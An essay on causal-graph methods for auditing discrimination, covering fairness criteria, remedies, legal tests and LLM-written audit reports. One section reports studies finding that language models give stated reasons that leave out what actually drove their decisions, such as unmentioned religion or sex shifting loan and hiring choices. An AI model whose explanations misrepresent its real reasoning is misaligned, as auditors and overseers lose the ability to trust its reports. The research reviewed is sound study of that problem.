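At the firm where one in ten recorded grades is wrong, an auditor finds the false direct effect of 0.056 and orders the firm to stop using marital status in bonus decisions. The firm never used it, so nothing changes and the gap stays at 12 percentage points. A year later the same calculation gives about the same result, and the auditor may suspect the firm of ignoring the order. It would be worse if the firm tried to comply by adjusting bonuses until married and unmarried people with the same recorded grade did equally well, because unmarried people would then do better than married people with the same actual grade.

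If the rule is a computer program, the auditor can avoid this mistake by checking whether marital status is an input. Deleting that input doesn't require a graph, but the auditor needs one when marital status also influences the decision through another input, such as grade.

The safest inputs are the attribute's non-descendants, which the method of Zuo and colleagues can often identify even when some arrows lack a direction. With an elicited graph, the guarantee of counterfactual fairness depends on the arrows that lead out of the attribute. If one of these arrows is false, the rule's designer discards a harmless input, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A missing or reversed arrow lets in an input that the attribute influences. In the GoT-CD graphs that had no arrow out of sex, every other variable would count as safe.

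Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*, use a criterion that needs only interventions, not counterfactuals about individuals. It lets the auditor name admissible variables, through which the attribute may legitimately affect the decision. Their example is physical strength in hiring for construction work. A prediction Ŷ is fair if, for any two values a and a′ of the attribute and any setting x of the admissible variables,

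P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a), do(admissible = x)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = a′), do(admissible = x)) for all y.

A rule that uses only admissible variables and non-descendants always meets this condition. The firm's bonus rule meets it if grade is admissible.

The method adds the prediction to the graph with an arrow from every input. The designer chose those arrows, so only the links between inputs have to be discovered. If some of these links have no direction, the data still determine the probabilities in the formula, as long as no undirected link joins the attribute or an admissible variable to any of the remaining variables. Otherwise, Zuo and colleagues try every valid direction for the undirected links and average the unfairness over the resulting graphs. An auditor should also look at the worst case, because the average can be low even when the rule is badly unfair under one graph.

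Using only safe inputs can leave little to predict with. In a dataset of 32,581 borrowers with age as the sensitive attribute, Zuo and colleagues found no non-descendants of age, so they could not build the strict rule. Their alternative trains a predictor on every variable and adds a penalty for unfairness. In simulations, some penalty settings made this predictor about as fair as the strict rule and about as accurate as an unconstrained predictor. However, the main simulations derived the partly directed graph from the true graph, so they did not test graphs with wrong arrows. Like the earlier method, this one assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias.

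*Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) addresses the first of those assumptions. A classifier that is fair under the assumed graph will be unfair in use if the graph omits a common cause. The thesis develops tools to calculate how unfair the classifier could become for a given amount of hidden confounding. An auditor who has to approve a new rule could ask for that figure along with the graph.

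### What a causal constraint can cost

Causal fairness criteria can have unwelcome results even when the graph is right. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) simulates 100,000 college applicants. In its graph, race affects educational opportunities, which affect academic preparation, and both opportunities and preparation affect test scores. The admissions committee knows only each applicant's race and test score. Counterfactual fairness then requires the committee to admit every applicant with the same probability, regardless of score. A path-specific version that blocks only the path from race through opportunities to test scores has the same result.

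This is because the criterion requires the applicants with the highest chance of admission to have a chance equal to the average for the applicants they would have been if their race were different. An average can equal the maximum only if everyone in it has the maximum. If any score is possible in that other world, all applicants of the other race must also have the highest chance, and repeating the argument extends this to everyone.

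The same thing happens at the firm if it may use only grade and marital status, and marriage must not affect anyone's chance of a bonus by any route. Many unmarried juniors would have been senior if married, so they must have the same chance as the married seniors. Similar comparisons connect all the employees, so everyone must have the same chance, whether senior or junior. With the current number of bonuses, that chance would be 48%. If the firm only has to avoid using marital status directly, its present rule passes. How much the firm must change its rule therefore depends on which routes the auditor forbids.

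Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a more general result about policies that satisfy counterfactual fairness, path-specific fairness or either of two related criteria. For almost every distribution of applicants, some feasible alternative is better than such a policy according to every member of a broad class of decision-makers. These decision-makers agree on how to rank applicants of the same race and on who is worth admitting at all, but may differ in how much they value diversity. In the simulated college, the alternatives produce more graduates and a more diverse student body.

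Nilforoshan and colleagues note that if a change of race shifted every score by the same number of points, the committee could satisfy the criterion by setting admission thresholds that differ by that number. They add that the lottery result does not apply when the criterion compares broader groups than people with identical records, although policies that satisfy such a criterion are still typically worse than an alternative. They also prove a similar result for ordinary equalized odds, so the problem is not limited to causal criteria.

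There are two further replies to these results. First, the better policies mostly set a different threshold for each race, so someone who thinks a college should never do this has no reason to prefer them, whatever they achieve. These policies may also be unlawful in the United States, since the Supreme Court has ended affirmative action in admissions. Second, the theorems concern rules forced to satisfy a criterion exactly, but an auditor can estimate how much of a gap runs through each route without requiring any effect to be zero. I think the results are a strong argument against turning an audit's formula into a design rule, but only a weak argument against the audit itself.

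### Changing a mediator

The firm could keep its bonus rule and promote more unmarried people. At present, 80% of married people and 40% of unmarried people are senior. To equalise these rates, the firm would have to promote 200 of its 300 unmarried juniors. If seniority itself raises the chance of a bonus from 30% to 60%, these promotions would produce 200 × 0.3 = 60 more bonuses. The bonus rate for unmarried people would rise from 42% to 54%, the same as the rate for married people.

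But suppose that grade has no effect on bonuses. The firm gives large client accounts to 80% of its married staff and 40% of its unmarried staff, and makes everyone who has such an account a senior. Sales to these clients earn bonuses, so 60% of the people with large accounts get one, compared with 30% of the others. The file doesn't list accounts, so its contents are the same as before. But promoting 200 unmarried juniors would not give them large accounts, so the bonus rate for unmarried staff would stay at 42% and the gap would stay at 12 points. If grade and accounts each caused half of the difference in bonus rates between seniors and juniors, the promotions would close half the gap.

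An auditor who reported only the total effect would be right in both cases, because marriage raises the chance of a bonus by 0.12 in each. Recommending promotions is justified only if grade really affects bonuses and no hidden cause explains the association between them.

The firm can act on the link between grade and bonus even if the auditor is unsure which way the arrow between marriage and grade points. Reversing that arrow completely changes the verdict, but promoting an unmarried junior still raises that person's chance of a bonus by 30 percentage points.

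Noise in the file still distorts the predicted effects of remedies. If one grade in ten is wrong, the auditor would expect equal promotion rates to close only 0.076 of the gap, when they would close all of it. Together with the false direct effect, this error would lead the auditor to underrate the useful remedy and overrate the useless one.

The prediction also assumes that everything else stays the same, which is doubtful if the budget for bonuses is fixed. The arrows in the graph don't show the effect of such a limit. Suppose the firm can still award only 480 bonuses, and seniors remain twice as likely as juniors to get one. With 800 seniors and 200 juniors, the rates fall to about 53% and 27%. The gap still closes, but both groups end up at 48%, which is 6 points lower than before for married people.

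A trial is the best way to check such a prediction. If the firm has to spread the promotions over two years anyway, it could draw lots to decide who is promoted first and compare bonuses after the first year. With 100 people in each group, a difference between 60% and 30% would be easy to detect. Drawing lots would also remove the need to know whether accounts, ability or anything else affects both grade and bonus.

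### Advising one person

Knowing that promotion helps on average is not enough to advise an individual. Take a junior who got no bonus last year and wants to know whether a promotion would have made the difference. Here are two sets of equations that both give bonuses to 60% of seniors and 30% of juniors:

| Share of employees who would get a bonus | Equations 1 | Equations 2 |
|---|---|---|
| In either grade | 30% | 0% |
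| Only as a senior | 30% | 60% |
| Only as a junior | 0% | 30% |
| In neither grade | 40% | 10% |

Under both sets, 70 of every 100 people would get no bonus as juniors. Under the first set, 30 of those 70 would get one as seniors, so the junior's chance of a bonus as a senior is 43%. Under the second, 60 of the 70 would, so the chance is 86%. Both sets fit the same graph and records. Even promoting people at random would not reveal which set is true, because nobody can observe the same person in both grades in the same year.

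Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, study advice on what a person should change to get a better decision from a known classifier, such as one that approves loans. They prove that, in general, without knowing the true structural equations, nobody can guarantee that this advice will work, whatever the amount or type of data. The exception is a change to a feature that affects no other feature, since its effect on the decision can be computed directly from the classifier.

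Two proposed methods recommend changes that will probably get a person approved. The first assumes that each variable equals some function of its direct causes plus Gaussian noise. It averages over many possible functions to produce a range of predictions for the individual. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of a change among people who share all the characteristics that the change would not affect. Both can recommend a change only if the expected score clears the approval threshold by a safety margin.

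Karimi and colleagues tested these methods on simulated loan applications with seven variables, including education, income and savings. The table gives the percentage of people for whom the advice would have worked under the true equations.

| Method | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of linear equations | 19 | 80 | 94 |
| One set of flexible equations | 41 | 87 | 92 |
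| Average over many equations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average over similar people | 94 | 95 | 100 |

The more reliable advice required people to make larger changes. For the logistic regression, the average change, measured relative to each variable's range, was 15.4% with linear equations, 18.0% with the average over equations and 23.7% with the average over similar people.

These results are a best case for an auditor with an elicited graph, because every method had the correct graph and there were no hidden common causes. Karimi and colleagues call these the minimum assumptions for causal reasoning from observational data alone. If only part of the graph is available, they recommend advising only changes whose effects can still be determined from the data. A reversed arrow in the graph could lead someone who follows the advice to spend years raising the wrong variable.

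The right method depends on what the background factors represent. If last year's result reflected something lasting about the junior, the individual calculation applies, and the answer is 43% or 86%, depending on which set of equations is used. If it reflected circumstances that will be different next year, the junior should expect the same 60% as any other senior under either set of equations.

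Advice to employees is a poor remedy for discrimination, even when it is correct. If marriage helps people get promoted, marrying would raise an unmarried employee's average chance of a bonus by 12 points, but advising employees to marry would not change how the firm promotes people.

### Acting on an elicited graph

The main studies of elicited graphs for fairness do not change an organisation's decisions. Okanović and colleagues come closest, but their system changes the text a language model generates, not how an employer promotes people. High scores in these studies therefore do not show that a firm would narrow a gap by acting on an elicited graph.

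Zanna and Sano ask practitioners to check the arrows against domain knowledge and run sensitivity analyses before drawing conclusions about discrimination. For a more direct test, the auditor could use the graph and the records to predict how much the policy will narrow the gap, and write the prediction down before the policy starts. The firm could then introduce the policy in randomly chosen branches. If the gap narrowed by about the predicted amount, that would support the arrows the prediction relied on, though not the rest of the graph.

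### Can anyone intervene on race or sex?

Auditors choose among these interventions by estimating the effects of race or sex, although the interventions themselves change neither. Some critics deny that a causal graph can represent such effects. A common objection is that nobody can change a driver's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, accepts that experimenters can get round this practical problem. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy wore white make-up to find out how people in New York would treat him.

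Her own objection is theoretical. She argues that changing a person's race while keeping everything else about them the same requires reducing race to its signs, such as skin colour. If race is instead a status that slavery, segregation and immigration law helped create, it affects what a person's other characteristics mean to other people, so no otherwise identical person exists for comparison. She concludes that identifying discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories consist of and a moral theory of fair treatment, and that no causal comparison can replace them.

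Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, criticize how causal graphs represent sex. Estimating a direct effect of sex on admission to Berkeley means changing sex while holding the choice of department fixed. This assumes modularity, meaning that each arrow is a separate mechanism that could change without altering the others. In a graph with an arrow from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass, modularity would imply that all Catholics could be sent to a synagogue on Saturdays instead without changing what being Catholic means. In their view, the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex means in society, not a separate thing that sex causes. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) extends the criticism to path-specific effects, which are also estimated by switching race in a graph and following the consequences.

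The usual reply is that an experimenter can change the perceived attribute. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known case, a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Because of the random assignment, this result doesn't depend on a causal graph. The firm in the example could run a similar test by giving its managers invented staff files that differ only in marital status. If the managers treated the files alike, the false direct effect of 0.056 would be much less credible.

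In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue that perceiving someone's race often includes forming beliefs about other things, such as income or a criminal record. Researchers who hold those beliefs constant remove part of what perceiving race involves, but if they let the beliefs vary, they may measure more than what counts as discrimination under the law or common morality. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann leave room for empirical tests, but want researchers to state and defend what they count as part of race and which differences in treatment they consider unjust.

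Mossé and colleagues try to keep the causal model while accepting that race is socially constructed. They compare race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at red objects pecks at a crimson one both because it is crimson and because it is red, which are descriptions of one cause at two levels of detail. Race is similarly a higher-level description of more specific features, such as names, schooling and social relations. Changing race always means changing some of these features, so the auditor has to list which ones count. "The effect of race" is a good summary only if different ways of changing race have similar effects. If a name on a résumé lowers callbacks by a third and a university associated with Black students has no effect, the auditor should report the two results separately.

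This seems the most useful answer for audits, because it turns a dispute about what race is into a list that others can challenge. But it does not justify every arrow in an elicited graph. Changing a name on a file tests one decision by one group of managers, so it supports changes to that decision. The arrow from sex to schooling stands for years of treatment by parents, teachers and classmates, and no experiment on an employer's perceptions can test it.

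The objection applies less to policies that change a mediator, because the gain from promoting people depends on what promotion does, not on what sex or marriage is. But it applies again when a policy is large enough to change the category itself. If half of all mathematics students were women, applicants, teachers and employers might think differently about women and mathematics, and estimates from the old records would then no longer predict outcomes.

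## What the explanations are worth

The people who order such changes usually have not seen the graph or the records, so they rely on an explanation. An audit built on an elicited graph can give them three kinds of explanation. The first is a breakdown by route, such as the finding that marriage raises the chance of a bonus by 12 percentage points at the firm that awards bonuses, all of it through promotion. The second is the language model's reason for drawing an arrow, such as "managers see married employees as more settled". The third is the written report for directors who do not read causal graphs.

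The breakdown is true if marriage affects bonuses by the route and amount it describes. It can be precise but wrong, as it was at Cedar, where the payroll office assigned grades after managers had set pay.

The reason a model gives for an arrow in its graph should be both correct and faithful. Suppose the model says that managers see married employees as more settled. This reason is correct if managers at this firm do see them that way, and faithful if it determined the model's answer. The model might instead have drawn the arrow because many published graphs contain it, then produced a sensible sentence about managers.

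The written report is accurate if it gives the right figures, interprets them correctly and includes the conditions they depend on. Even if every number were copied correctly, the report would mislead the directors if it left out that reversing one arrow cuts the effect from 12 points to zero.

### A pipeline that writes its own report

FairMind, the tool that Berarducci and colleagues released in April 2026, automates both the breakdown and the report. After the user assigns the variables' roles, the tool computes the effects and writes them to a structured file. GPT-5 mini then writes the report from this file and a long prompt.

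The prompt assigns the model the role of a statistician and specifies the headings, the order of the effects and the number of decimals. It forbids invented numbers and requires a note wherever something is missing from the file. The closing paragraph must state which group does worse and whether the gap is mainly direct, indirect or "spurious" (due to confounders).

These rules are sensible, but they are all instructions to the model. Berarducci and colleagues describe no program that checks the finished text against the file. Such a program could easily catch a wrong number, but not a misreading of a correct one. In their second analysis of the Adult data, the indirect effect of being female on the chance of a low income is −0.0104. The tool computes this effect with women as the baseline, so the figure means that if women had men's hours and occupations, their chance of a low income would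 fall by about one percentage point. The change of baseline appears in one line of the prompt. A model that overlooked that line could misread the minus sign and report that working patterns favour women, even though every number in its text matched the file.

The share credited to each mediator can be similarly misleading. Berarducci and colleagues prove that the order in which the tool switches the mediators doesn't affect the shares if the model is linear and the mediators are independent given the attribute and the confounders. Otherwise, the order can change the shares a great deal. Suppose a bonus requires both a certificate and a full-time contract, and that men have both and women neither. Switching women's contracts first changes nothing because they still lack the certificate, so the certificate gets credit for the whole effect. In the opposite order, the contract gets it. The prompt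 explicitly requires the shares but not the order used to compute them.

Averages can also hide effects. For race and income in the Adult data, the total effects for six pairs of groups range from −0.126 to 0.095, but their average is 0.006. Berarducci and colleagues warn about this and recommend looking at each pair separately.

The evaluation of FairMind's reports consists of one side-by-side example, with data on 395 school students, gender as the attribute, passing an exam as the outcome and study time as the mediator. A language model that worked directly from the records got the total effect wrong and drew a false conclusion about study time. It also used 15,150 tokens, compared with 5,673 for FairMind. This is a good reason to leave the arithmetic to ordinary software, which also keeps personal records away from the model. But the example barely tests the reports themselves, since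 nobody counted errors over many reports or checked what non-experts understood from them.

The more serious errors happen before the model writes anything. A report on the Adult dataset that followed every rule would still describe the gap as mainly direct or mainly spurious depending on which confounders were chosen. With family relationship as a confounder, Berarducci and colleagues describe the result as "demonstrating no substantial discrimination".

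That result depends on comparisons with very little data behind them, because the records list almost no women as husbands and almost no men as wives. FairMind adds one to every count so that no probability is zero, which gives an empty group a 50% chance of a low income. The total effect therefore compares actual husbands with hypothetical female ones. The prompt tells the model to use only the file, so an explanation that used general knowledge to point out this problem would break that rule. The prompt also doesn't require margins of error or a statement of the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. Adding the assumptions and the alternative roles to the file would fix part of this.

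### Whether a model's reasons determine its answers

Some designers want a recorded reason for every arrow. Thorat, Kolla and colleagues (2026) call this "decision traceability" in *GENESIS*. Their program keeps an arrow for one of three reasons: statistical scores support it, both the data and a language model indicate that the two variables are close neighbours in the graph, or a judging model rates it above rival explanations such as a common cause.

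GENESIS achieves 100% traceability on every dataset only because the program admits no arrow without a justification. On the 20-variable Child network with 1,000 records, its graphs still had an average of 6.8 missing, extra or reversed arrows. Agreement about neighbours settled between 46% and 100% of the arrows in the five test graphs, but the prompt tells the model to list neighbours without explanation, so for these arrows the log shows that a model agreed but not why.

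For an audit, the larger gap is that the formal definition covers only arrows in the final graph. If no model proposes an arrow from sex to another variable, its absence needs no justification under that definition.

The best evidence on whether stated reasons are faithful comes from other kinds of decision, so applying it to arrows takes an extra step. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They had 18 models answer questions such as whether a described person earns more than $50,000, and explain each answer. Five other models then predicted the answer for a slightly different person, with and without the explanation. The score is

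(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

so an increase from 80% to 85% would score 0.25. The actual scores ran from 0.11 to 0.37, and a model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer. Stated reasons therefore carry real information.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not intervening. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. On the income task, misleading explanations were linked to education and occupation, two mediators that an audit of pay relies on heavily, but not to sex or race. Explanations misled all five predictors about 1.4 times as often when the two people differed in education.

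*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for influences on models' decisions that the models leave out of their stated reasoning. It changed one detail in applications for jobs, loans and university places, and checked whether the models cited that detail. Adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approvals by 3.7 percentage points. Where the decision changed, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of cases. In the paper's example, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version of the application and acceptable in the other. In hiring, several models favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names by about 3 to 5 percentage points, mostly without citing sex or race.

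The two studies are compatible. An influence that changes three or four decisions in a hundred would hardly affect Mayne and colleagues' score, but an auditor would want to know about it.

A more direct test is to change the input to address the stated reason and see whether the decision changes. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among short profiles and name a fact missing from one they rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. In a trial with three models and four options, the added fact moved the choice to the rejected candidate more often than an irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. The effect was not significant with three other models, or with six options. In about 32% of specific complaints, the profile already contained the fact named as missing.

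An auditor could test the reason for an arrow in the same way. If the model's explanation for sex → pay is individual wage bargaining, the auditor can add to the description of the pay variable that a fixed scale sets everyone's pay, then run the query again. If the arrow stays and only the reason changes, bargaining probably did not determine the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that both answers and explanations can vary between runs on the same input, so the test needs several repeats and an irrelevant edit for comparison.

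Asking a model for reasons does not guard against confident mistakes. Of the prompts Kumar and colleagues used, the one that combined worked examples with brief reasoning produced the most false arrows at high confidence. A second model may also be a poor judge of the reasons. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tested whether models can tell when one true statement explains another, and found that they rely on how similar the two are in meaning. A second model could therefore accept a reason that is on topic but does not explain the arrow.

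An auditor can still use the reasons as leads. An interview or an experiment with invented staff files could help determine whether managers see married employees as more settled, regardless of how the model produced that explanation.

### The same route, justified or not

Even a correct breakdown doesn't settle whether anybody discriminated. Suppose men at a firm earn six dollars an hour more than women, entirely because more of the men have degrees. If the work requires a degree, an auditor may treat schooling as a justified reason for the gap and report no discrimination. But if the work doesn't require one, and the local colleges turned women away for years, then the employer's degree requirement lowers women's pay today because of past exclusion, and the auditor may report the same six dollars as indirect discrimination.

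Relabelling a mediator can even reverse the direction of the verdict. Binkytė, Grozdanovski and Zhioua simulate a hiring process in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, with political affiliation as the sensitive attribute. Being liberal lowers the chance of being hired by 11.7 percentage points directly. It raises the chance by 13.5 points through community service, which liberals do more of, and by 2.7 points through place of residence. Adding up the routes that count as unfair gives:

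| Routes counted as unfair | Effect on liberals' chance of being hired |
|---|---|
| Direct only | −11.7 points |
| Direct and residence | −9.0 points |
| Direct, residence and community service | +4.5 points |

Binkytė and colleagues treat community service as an explaining variable and residence as a proxy, which corresponds to the middle row. Someone who thinks community service is irrelevant to the job would use the last row and conclude that the process favours liberals. (The sum there differs from the total effect of 2.7 points because effects estimated one route at a time need not add up.)

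Two of their general rules are open to challenge. The first is that a direct effect can never be justified. But the direct effect includes every route whose mediator is missing from the data, so leaving out work experience, as the Current Population Survey does, could cause a possibly legitimate difference to be counted as discrimination. The second is that one explaining variable is enough to justify a whole route. Under this rule, the route race → neighbourhood → schooling → pay would be acceptable because it passes through schooling, even if segregation determined which schools people could attend.

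Zanna and colleagues would have analysts document the assumptions, and have domain experts, lawyers and the people affected help decide which routes are permissible. In a lawsuit, the court decides. In FairMind, nobody is clearly responsible for this decision. The user enters each variable's role but not whether its route is legitimate, while the prompt requires an interpretation of every effect "in terms of fairness and potential discrimination", so the language model ends up making the judgement. It would be better for the auditor to record whether each route was labelled legitimate, and by whom, before seeing any estimates. Publishing the estimates for each route would then let readers apply different labels.

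### What a court would want to know

Liability for discrimination typically depends on whether the person would have had a different outcome but for the protected characteristic (the "but-for" test). Binkytė and colleagues argue that this question can be expressed mathematically as a causal effect but not as a comparison of rates.

The fit is imperfect because average effects don't settle an individual claimant's case, just as they didn't settle the junior's question about promotion. Suppose marriage raises the chance of a bonus from 42% to 54%, and an unmarried employee who got no bonus brings a claim. Of every 100 unmarried employees, 58 get no bonus. If marriage never prevents anyone from getting a bonus, 12 of those 58, or 21%, would have received one if married. Without that assumption, the two rates are consistent with up to 54 of the 58, or 93%. A court that asks what is more likely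 than not could therefore accept the audit and still be unable to decide this employee's case.

Binkytė and colleagues add a second test, of whether the outcome would have been different if the organisation had not used an algorithm. They compare the attribute's total effect on past human decisions with its total effect on the algorithm's predictions. When people made the decisions in their simulated hiring process, being liberal raised an applicant's chance of being hired by 2.7 percentage points. With an algorithm that relied heavily on residence, being liberal lowered that chance by 8.4 points, even though the algorithm did not use political affiliation. If the two effects match, the organisation's long-standing practices may be at fault. If the algorithm enlarges or introduces a disadvantage, an auditor would examine its design and use.

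This comparison is practical because it doesn't require access to the algorithm's code. However, it needs a causal graph and records of human decisions, and those records may not show how people would decide today. It can also miss a change in the causal path, since an algorithm that removed a direct effect and added an equal one through residence would count as a match.

Evidence is often harder to get than to analyse. Binkytė and colleagues report that in *Loomis*, a US case about the use of the COMPAS risk score, the court relied on experts' general opinion of the system instead of evidence about how it had scored the defendant. They see the same difficulty with opaque systems in Canada, where *Ewert* was about ethnic bias in predictions of reoffending.

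EU law gives people some rights to an explanation, but not to a breakdown by route. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun* that, under data protection law, a person must be able to understand which of their data an automated decision used, and how. Article 86 of the AI Act covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit. It entitles people significantly affected by a decision to learn what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. Binkytė and colleagues object that a rejected applicant may need the explanation to discover the effect that entitles them to it. When they wrote, no court had interpreted Article 86.

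The EU withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let victims request evidence about high-risk systems and created a presumption against defendants who refused. The revised Product Liability Directive, which became law, does not cover discrimination.

A judge without technical training must be able to understand evidence presented in court, and independent experts must be able to check it. In the United States, it must also satisfy the *Daubert* standard for expert testimony. Binkytė and colleagues expect courts to prefer simple statistics unless a causal model comes with strong justification. An elicited graph would be hard to defend in court if the only support for an arrow were the language model's stated reason, since that reason may not explain the model's answer. Testimony from a payroll manager that grades are set before pay would be far more persuasive.

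### "No route found" and "no effect"

To keep these two findings apart, as Zanna and colleagues recommend, an auditor can match the wording to what happened:

| What happened in the audit | What the auditor can write |
|---|---|
| The program never sent the model a question about race and pay | The audit did not examine this route |
| The model or algorithm drew no route from race to pay | This method found no route |
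| The direction of an arrow on the route stayed open | The audit could not determine whether race affects pay this way |
| The graph includes the route, and the estimated effect is between −1% and 1% of pay | If the graph and records are sound, any average effect by this route is small |

Only the last row contains an estimate from the records, while the others describe the limits of a method. Automated reporting makes the two more likely to be confused, because a results file would show 0 both for an effect that has no arrow in the graph and for an effect estimated at zero. A model given only that file could not tell them apart, so the file needs a separate entry for effects that the graph rules out in advance.

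Even a well-estimated zero applies only to the variables in the data. Zanna and colleagues give the example of data that include people's schooling but not their unequal access to it. Schooling then looks like a personal characteristic, and the explanation leaves out the institutions behind it. They also want auditors to treat "unresolved" as a proper result and to state what remains open, why it matters and what evidence could settle it. At the firm with the bonuses, auditors would report that the direction of the arrow between marriage and grade is unresolved and that wedding and promotion dates could settle it.

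## The conditional view: report only what holds across several graphs

Until the auditors get the wedding and promotion dates, they have two graphs of the same firm and no reason to prefer either. On the conditional view, they keep both. They treat a graph drawn from a language model as one hypothesis, add others from the records and from people who know the firm, and report only findings that hold under all of them.

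### Listing the graphs and reporting a range

In the firm's original records, marriage and bonuses are independent within each grade. Three graphs fit this pattern:

| Graph | Total effect of marriage | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marriage → grade → bonus | 0.12 | 0 |
| Marriage ← grade → bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Marriage ← grade ← bonus | 0 | 0 |

The total effect is therefore between 0 and 0.12, while the direct effect is zero under every graph. If the records are accurate and no cause is missing, the auditor can report that the firm does not use marital status directly, but can't give a single figure for the total effect. The firm sets grades before it awards bonuses, which rules out the third graph but doesn't narrow the range. Averaging the total effects from the remaining two graphs would give 0.06, which is wrong under both.

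Listing graphs is practical for the datasets that fairness researchers use. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, ran three discovery algorithms on six datasets and got between one and 32 possible graphs each time. For the Adult data, GES produced four and PC produced 32. An auditor who wants only the total effect can instead list the possible sets of direct causes and adjust for each in turn, because the estimate depends on which variables directly cause the attribute.

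Sometimes the graphs all imply an effect but disagree about its size. Suppose marriage correlates with both grade and overtime, each of which raises pay, and that grade and overtime are independent among people of the same marital status. In a linear model, the connection through grade is worth 3 dollars an hour and the one through overtime 2 dollars. The arrow between marriage and grade or the one between marriage and overtime could point towards marriage, but not both. If both did, marriage would be a collider, and grade and overtime would be dependent among people of the same marital status. At least one arrow must therefore leave marriage, so its total effect on pay is 5 dollars an hour (both arrows), 3 dollars (grade only) or 2 dollars (overtime only). The auditor can report an effect of at least 2 dollars an hour without knowing which graph is right.

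Zuo and colleagues turn this reasoning into an exact test of whether one variable affects another in every graph, in some or in none. *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs* (Su, Tan and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calculates bounds on counterfactual quantities over the whole equivalence class. Its algorithm works locally, so it doesn't have to list every graph, and it guards against the worst case.

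These ranges leave out a serious source of error, because all the graphs in an equivalence class contain the same links and differ only in direction. If noise or a small sample led PC to delete a real link, every graph in the class lacks it, and the range can be narrow but wrong. The auditor can start with a range from one algorithm's output, but also needs graphs from other sources that may contain different links.

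### Using only what the attribute certainly does not affect

The designer of a predictor can avoid choosing among the graphs by using only variables that the attribute doesn't affect in any of them. Zuo and colleagues measured how much accuracy this loses in simulations. The table shows their results for graphs with 10 variables and 20 arrows. Unfairness is the average difference between a person's prediction and the prediction for the same person with a different attribute.

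| Variables used | Unfairness | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.288 | 0.621 |
| All except the attribute | 0.200 | 0.637 |
| Those the attribute may not affect | 0.023 | 1.031 |
| Those it does not affect in the true graph | 0 | 1.065 |
| Those it certainly does not affect | 0 | 1.137 |

Most of the lost accuracy comes from requiring fairness, not from uncertainty about the graph. Requiring fairness raises the error from 0.621 to 1.065 even with the true graph, and not knowing the graph adds only 0.072. With 30 variables, the uncertainty adds more, raising the error from 0.849 to 1.024. These simulations derived the possible graphs from the true one, so none of the graphs had a wrong link.

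In an analysis of real data on 395 students, Zuo and colleagues assumed that nothing causes sex, which settles whether sex affects each of the other variables. In the graph they learned, sex affected only study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping sex and those variables raised the error only from 3.490 to 3.509 and reduced unfairness from 0.761 to zero. But the zero was calculated from the learned graph, so the predictor could still be unfair if the algorithm missed an arrow from sex to another variable.

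In Zuo and colleagues' 2024 extension, a prediction passes if changing the attribute shifts no outcome's probability by more than a chosen limit, ε. They explain that the method doesn't extend to path-specific or counterfactual fairness, because researchers had not worked out in general when a partly directed graph determines those quantities. So it suits an auditor who has to approve a rule better than one who has to identify the causal path behind a gap.

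Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to estimate a less detailed graph. Chikahara (2026), in *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty*, learns a graph over clusters of variables, which is much easier to estimate than one over individual variables. The standard fairness model makes a similar simplification.

### Looking only for the direct arrow

If the question is whether a decision uses the attribute directly, most of the graph is irrelevant. LD3, the method of Maasch, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *Local Causal Discovery for Structural Evidence of Direct Discrimination*, looks only for the direct causes of the outcome:

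1. It discards variables unrelated to both the attribute and the outcome, and those related to the outcome only through the attribute.
2. It sets aside variables that are independent of the attribute overall but associated with it among people with the same outcome. This pattern marks a separate cause of the outcome.
3. From the rest, it keeps each variable that still predicts the outcome after adjustment for the attribute and all the other candidates. It then tests the variables it set aside in a similar way.
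4. It checks whether the attribute still predicts the outcome after adjustment for the confounders and mediators it kept. If so, it reports a direct arrow.

The number of tests LD3 runs grows only linearly with the number of variables. LD3 adjusts for grade whether marriage affects grade or grade affects marriage, so it does not need to establish the direction. However, it cannot separate confounders from mediators, so it does not estimate the indirect effect.

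To measure the direct effect, Maasch and colleagues average the controlled direct effect over the mediators m and other covariates s:

Σ_m,s [E(Y | a₁, s, m) − E(Y | a₀, s, m)] P(m) P(s)

A nonzero value implies a direct effect, but a zero could come from opposite effects that cancel out.

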